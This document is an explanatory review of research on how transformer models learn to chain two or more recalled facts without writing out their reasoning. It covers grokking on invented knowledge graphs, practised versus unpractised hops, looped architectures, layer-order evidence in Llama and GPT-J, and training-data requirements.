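Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, proposed an explanation of how a model acquires a second copy of a fact. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a random graph of invented entities. The training data contained every individual fact and some two-hop chains. The chains used only 95% of the facts (called "practised" here), so the model learned the other 5% ("unpractised") only on their own.

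The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9% of new chains made from practised facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Accuracy on chains made from unpractised facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much a model has to store. In one of their settings, training included 38,000 practised facts and 273,600 chains, or 7.2 per fact. A model that memorises everything must store all 311,600 answers. A model that chains needs one copy of each fact in its early layers and at most one more in its later layers, for a total of at most 76,000. Training gradually favours the more compact solution, and a stronger penalty on large weights speeds this up. But nothing in the training data requires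 a copy of an unpractised fact in the later layers, so the model doesn't store one there.

A second task supports this explanation. The same kind of model could correctly identify which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, such as age, even with unpractised facts. Neither fact depends on the other, so the model could look up both in its early layers and compare them in later ones. Greenblatt similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro was much better at adding two recalled numbers than at chaining two facts.

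Long training can also remove the need for some reasoning when a question is asked. In a harder comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld the ages of some entities and gave only comparisons with others. The small model inferred most of the missing ages during training and then answered 99% of questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, had the relevant facts in the prompt but did little or no better than chance.

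### Why only the second hop needs practice

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same set-up in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* to find out which hop causes the failure. They gave each of 2,000 invented entities 20 facts and trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model. As before, 95% of the facts were practised. They tested all four combinations of practised and unpractised hops.

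When both facts were practised, the model eventually answered every new question correctly. It also learned, more slowly, to answer over 80% of questions in which only the second fact was practised. When the second fact was not practised, the model answered almost no questions correctly after 3.5 million training steps, whether or not the first fact was practised.

A swapping test shows why the first hop is less prone to failure. After the model has worked out "Stevie Wonder" from "the singer of 'Superstition'", researchers can replace its internal state for him at layer 5 with the state it forms after "the singer of 'Sir Duke'", another of his songs. If the model still answers "Lula", his mother's name, it represents him in much the same way in both cases.

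Early in training, equivalent swaps between invented facts usually broke the answer. Swaps began to work for practised facts at about the time the model learned to chain them, and for unpractised facts later, as the model learned to handle them as first hops. So if an unpractised first hop produces the bridge entity in the usual form, the model can then follow a second hop it has practised.

In another test of the later layers, a fixed linear formula could convert the state at layer 5 into the state at the last layer almost perfectly for single-fact questions. The early layers had already found the answer, and the later ones only turned it into output. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the later layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

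Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by blocking the flow of information in layers 6 to 8. Cutting those layers off from the entity in a single-fact question barely changed accuracy, but cutting them off from the bridge entity in a two-hop question reduced it almost to zero. Training on a single fact thus teaches only the early layers to look it up.

Practice with a fact as the first hop doesn't prepare a model to use it as the second. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the training chains used certain facts only as first hops, and the model failed on new chains that needed those facts as second hops. The model did learn to handle unpractised first hops when 80% of facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

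This could explain why, in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B sometimes got from Nadia through Scala to Scala's creator, but not from Russ through Hay to Showing. The model had probably practiced using facts about Scala while training on ordinary text, but the fact about Hay was new and had never appeared in a chain.

### Reusing the same layers

If the later layers lack a fact, they can be trained on it directly. Zhang and colleagues gave layers 6 to 8 of their trained model extra training on the unpractised facts, using the model's internal states for the entity and relation as input, as those layers would receive them in a two-hop question. This took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. Accuracy on unpractised second hops rose substantially, although the extra training contained no new two-hop questions, so the architecture does not make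 these chains impossible.

The other remedy is to let the model use the same layers twice. In the looped model, layers 5 to 8 have the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so whatever the model learns for the first hop is available for the second. The table shows the accuracy of the GPT-style looped model on invented facts and on text based on Wikidata.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata text |
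|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 84% | 66% |

Looping works only if the first pass produces the bridge entity in a form that the same layers can use as input. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's state for a bridge entity at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when the question named that entity. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

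The size of the gain varies. Zhang and colleagues found that a Llama-style looped model scored only 54% on invented chains with two unpractised facts. They report the GPT-style model's score on these chains as 84% in one place and 60% in another. A four-layer looped model reached only about 10%, and deeper ones did better. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped model trained on two-hop questions had "far from perfect" accuracy, especially outside its training conditions. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that sharing layers helped with unpractised facts, but that this ability took much longer to appear than the ability to chain practised ones.

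The Wikidata test is also easier than ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 very well-connected people, their neighbours and the facts among them, which gave far more chains per fact than most of a knowledge graph would. But they limited each answer to at most 20% of the chains with the same two relations, so a score of 66% is hard to explain by guessing.

A looped model might also follow longer chains than it saw in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) treats this as a separate challenge from using unpractised facts. Zhang and colleagues tested only two-hop questions with two passes through the shared layers, so their results don't show whether more passes would allow more hops.

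### Whether large models follow the hops in order

The layer account implies that a bridge entity should become readable before any entity that depends on it. Liu and colleagues dispute this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, published in January 2026. They applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Among questions where both the final answer and the first bridge entity became readable in Llama, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

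They argue that the early layers recall many related entities at once, some more strongly than others, instead of following the hops in order. Deeper layers then pick out the answer. If so, when the model processes "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", Lula could be readable from its layers before Stevie Wonder is. The model would fail when its early layers recall the later entities too weakly, or when its deeper layers don't amplify the right one enough. Back-patching would then work by strengthening the early recall, so its success doesn't show which account is right.

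The inversion is less general than the overall percentages suggest. In GPT-J, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at around layer 9 on average, after the first bridge entity at around layer 5. In Llama, the final answer came first by 1.4 layers on average, but filtering out unreliable Patchscopes descriptions reduced the lead to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. Noise is a concern in early layers, where Patchscopes can name a common country or city by chance.

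Shortcuts may also explain part of the effect. The questions came from MQuAKE, the benchmark in which Ju and colleagues found many opportunities for shortcuts. If a model has memorised a pairing of the first and last entities, the final answer should become readable early. Liu and colleagues required their models to know each individual fact, but a model could meet this requirement and still have memorised the pairing.

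An entity can also be readable without affecting the answer. Ye and colleagues could read practised bridge entities from their small model 92% of the time before it could chain facts at all. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether early recall affects answers by disturbing the models' internal states. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the end of the prompt lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the starting entity. In Llama, the starting entity mattered much more. Early recall thus seems to have influenced answers least in GPT-J, where the inversion was clearest.

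The objection about readability also applies to much of the evidence that models work through hops in order, including the layer numbers from Biran and colleagues. Stronger evidence comes from changing one entity inside a model and seeing how the answer changes. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small model trained on four-hop chains. Changing the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in deeper layers. A model can therefore learn to work through hops in order, but large models trained on ordinary text may mix this with direct associations.

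### How many chains a model has to practise

Wang and colleagues found that the number of training chains per fact determined how quickly a model learned to chain facts. With 18 chains per fact, the model reached 97% on new chains built from practised facts before it had fully fitted its training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed had no such effect. More text of the same kind might therefore add facts without making a model better at combining them.

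Real collections of facts can have far fewer chains per fact than required. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, put the minimum at about 3.6 chains per fact for models like GPT-2, while Zhang and colleagues put it at about 5.4. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Abramov and colleagues counted only one chain for every two facts. They used a language model to write additional facts and chains, and found that even false ones could help, because they made the model rely on the relations between entities instead of memorised answers.

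Abramov and colleagues report accuracy of up to 95–100%, but the result near 100% is for comparison questions, which don't require chaining. According to Zhang and colleagues, the extra data raised the ratio to 6.25 and let the model chain practised facts, but not unpractised ones.

A rough calculation suggests that sparse graphs alone don't contain enough multi-hop chains for a model to practice on. Abramov and colleagues estimate that a large, randomly connected graph has at most about bⁿ⁻¹ n-hop chains for each single fact, where b is the number of facts per entity. For Freebase, b is about 1.4, which gives at most about 1.4 two-hop chains per fact. Real graphs are not random, and their most connected parts contain many more chains. Zhang and colleagues' selection from Wikidata had 9.6 training chains per fact. A model trained on a whole graph would therefore get most of its practice around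 well-connected entities.

Longer chains need much more training data. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations each, using separate sets of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The three- and four-hop figures below are the smallest training sets tested that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions. The last column is for a curriculum in which the model learned shorter chains first. It doesn't count the shorter questions.

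| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions | Training questions with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | n/a |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100,000 |

With 20,000 three-hop training questions, the model's accuracy was only 2.5%, even though each fact appeared about ten times on average in each position in the chain. Yao and colleagues traced the problem to the number of relation combinations, which grows twentyfold with each hop. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops of a four-hop chain, 20,000 questions were enough for the model to learn the task.

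The curriculum helped because the model could build each new hop on those it had already learned. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less. Ordinary training text doesn't come in this order, but it contains many more short chains than long ones, so these figures probably don't translate directly into requirements for a large model.

Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops in the worst case. If a model has L layers, d numbers in each internal state, H attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and p bits of precision per number, then answering every k-hop question requires

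L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the starting entity doesn't affect which words the model attends to. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, H = 12 and p = 16, the denominator in the formula is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The proof shows that depth matters for long enough chains, but it doesn't explain why real models perform poorly on three or four hops.

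### From small models to frontier models

Training a small model from scratch lets researchers control every fact and chain in its training data. They can rule out memorised answers and change one condition at a time, which outsiders cannot do with Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. This provides strong evidence about why small models fail, but how far it applies to frontier models is less certain.

Within the range tested, size made little difference. Wang and colleagues found that larger models learned in fewer steps but still failed on unpractised facts, and Yao and colleagues found the same need for large amounts of data in models of up to 770 million parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and their training differs in kind as well as amount. Most of the small models were trained on each fact in one fixed form, whereas ordinary text states a fact in many ways and often refers to people without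 naming them. An article that mentions "the singer" and then names his mother may give a model practice in recalling her from an unnamed bridge entity, even though the article contains no two-hop question.

Larger models may not strictly follow the small-model rule. When Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7b an invented second hop, the correct two-hop answer moved up the model's ranking. A higher ranking is a weaker result than producing the answer, but it is more than one would expect from the small models.

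The recent gains in silent chaining also don't show whether the architecture or the training is the cause. GPT-6 Astra is a looped model and can sometimes answer five-hop questions, as we would expect from the layer account. But its training also differs from that of earlier models. Separating the two effects would require large models that differ only in whether they reuse their layers.

If the pattern from small models carries over to ordinary large ones, the direction of a path through a knowledge graph should matter. A model should be better at going from an obscure singer to her country and then to its capital than from a famous song to its little-known drummer and then to his birthplace. The last step of the first path is a fact that many texts combine with others, but the drummer's birthplace may have appeared in the training data only on its own.
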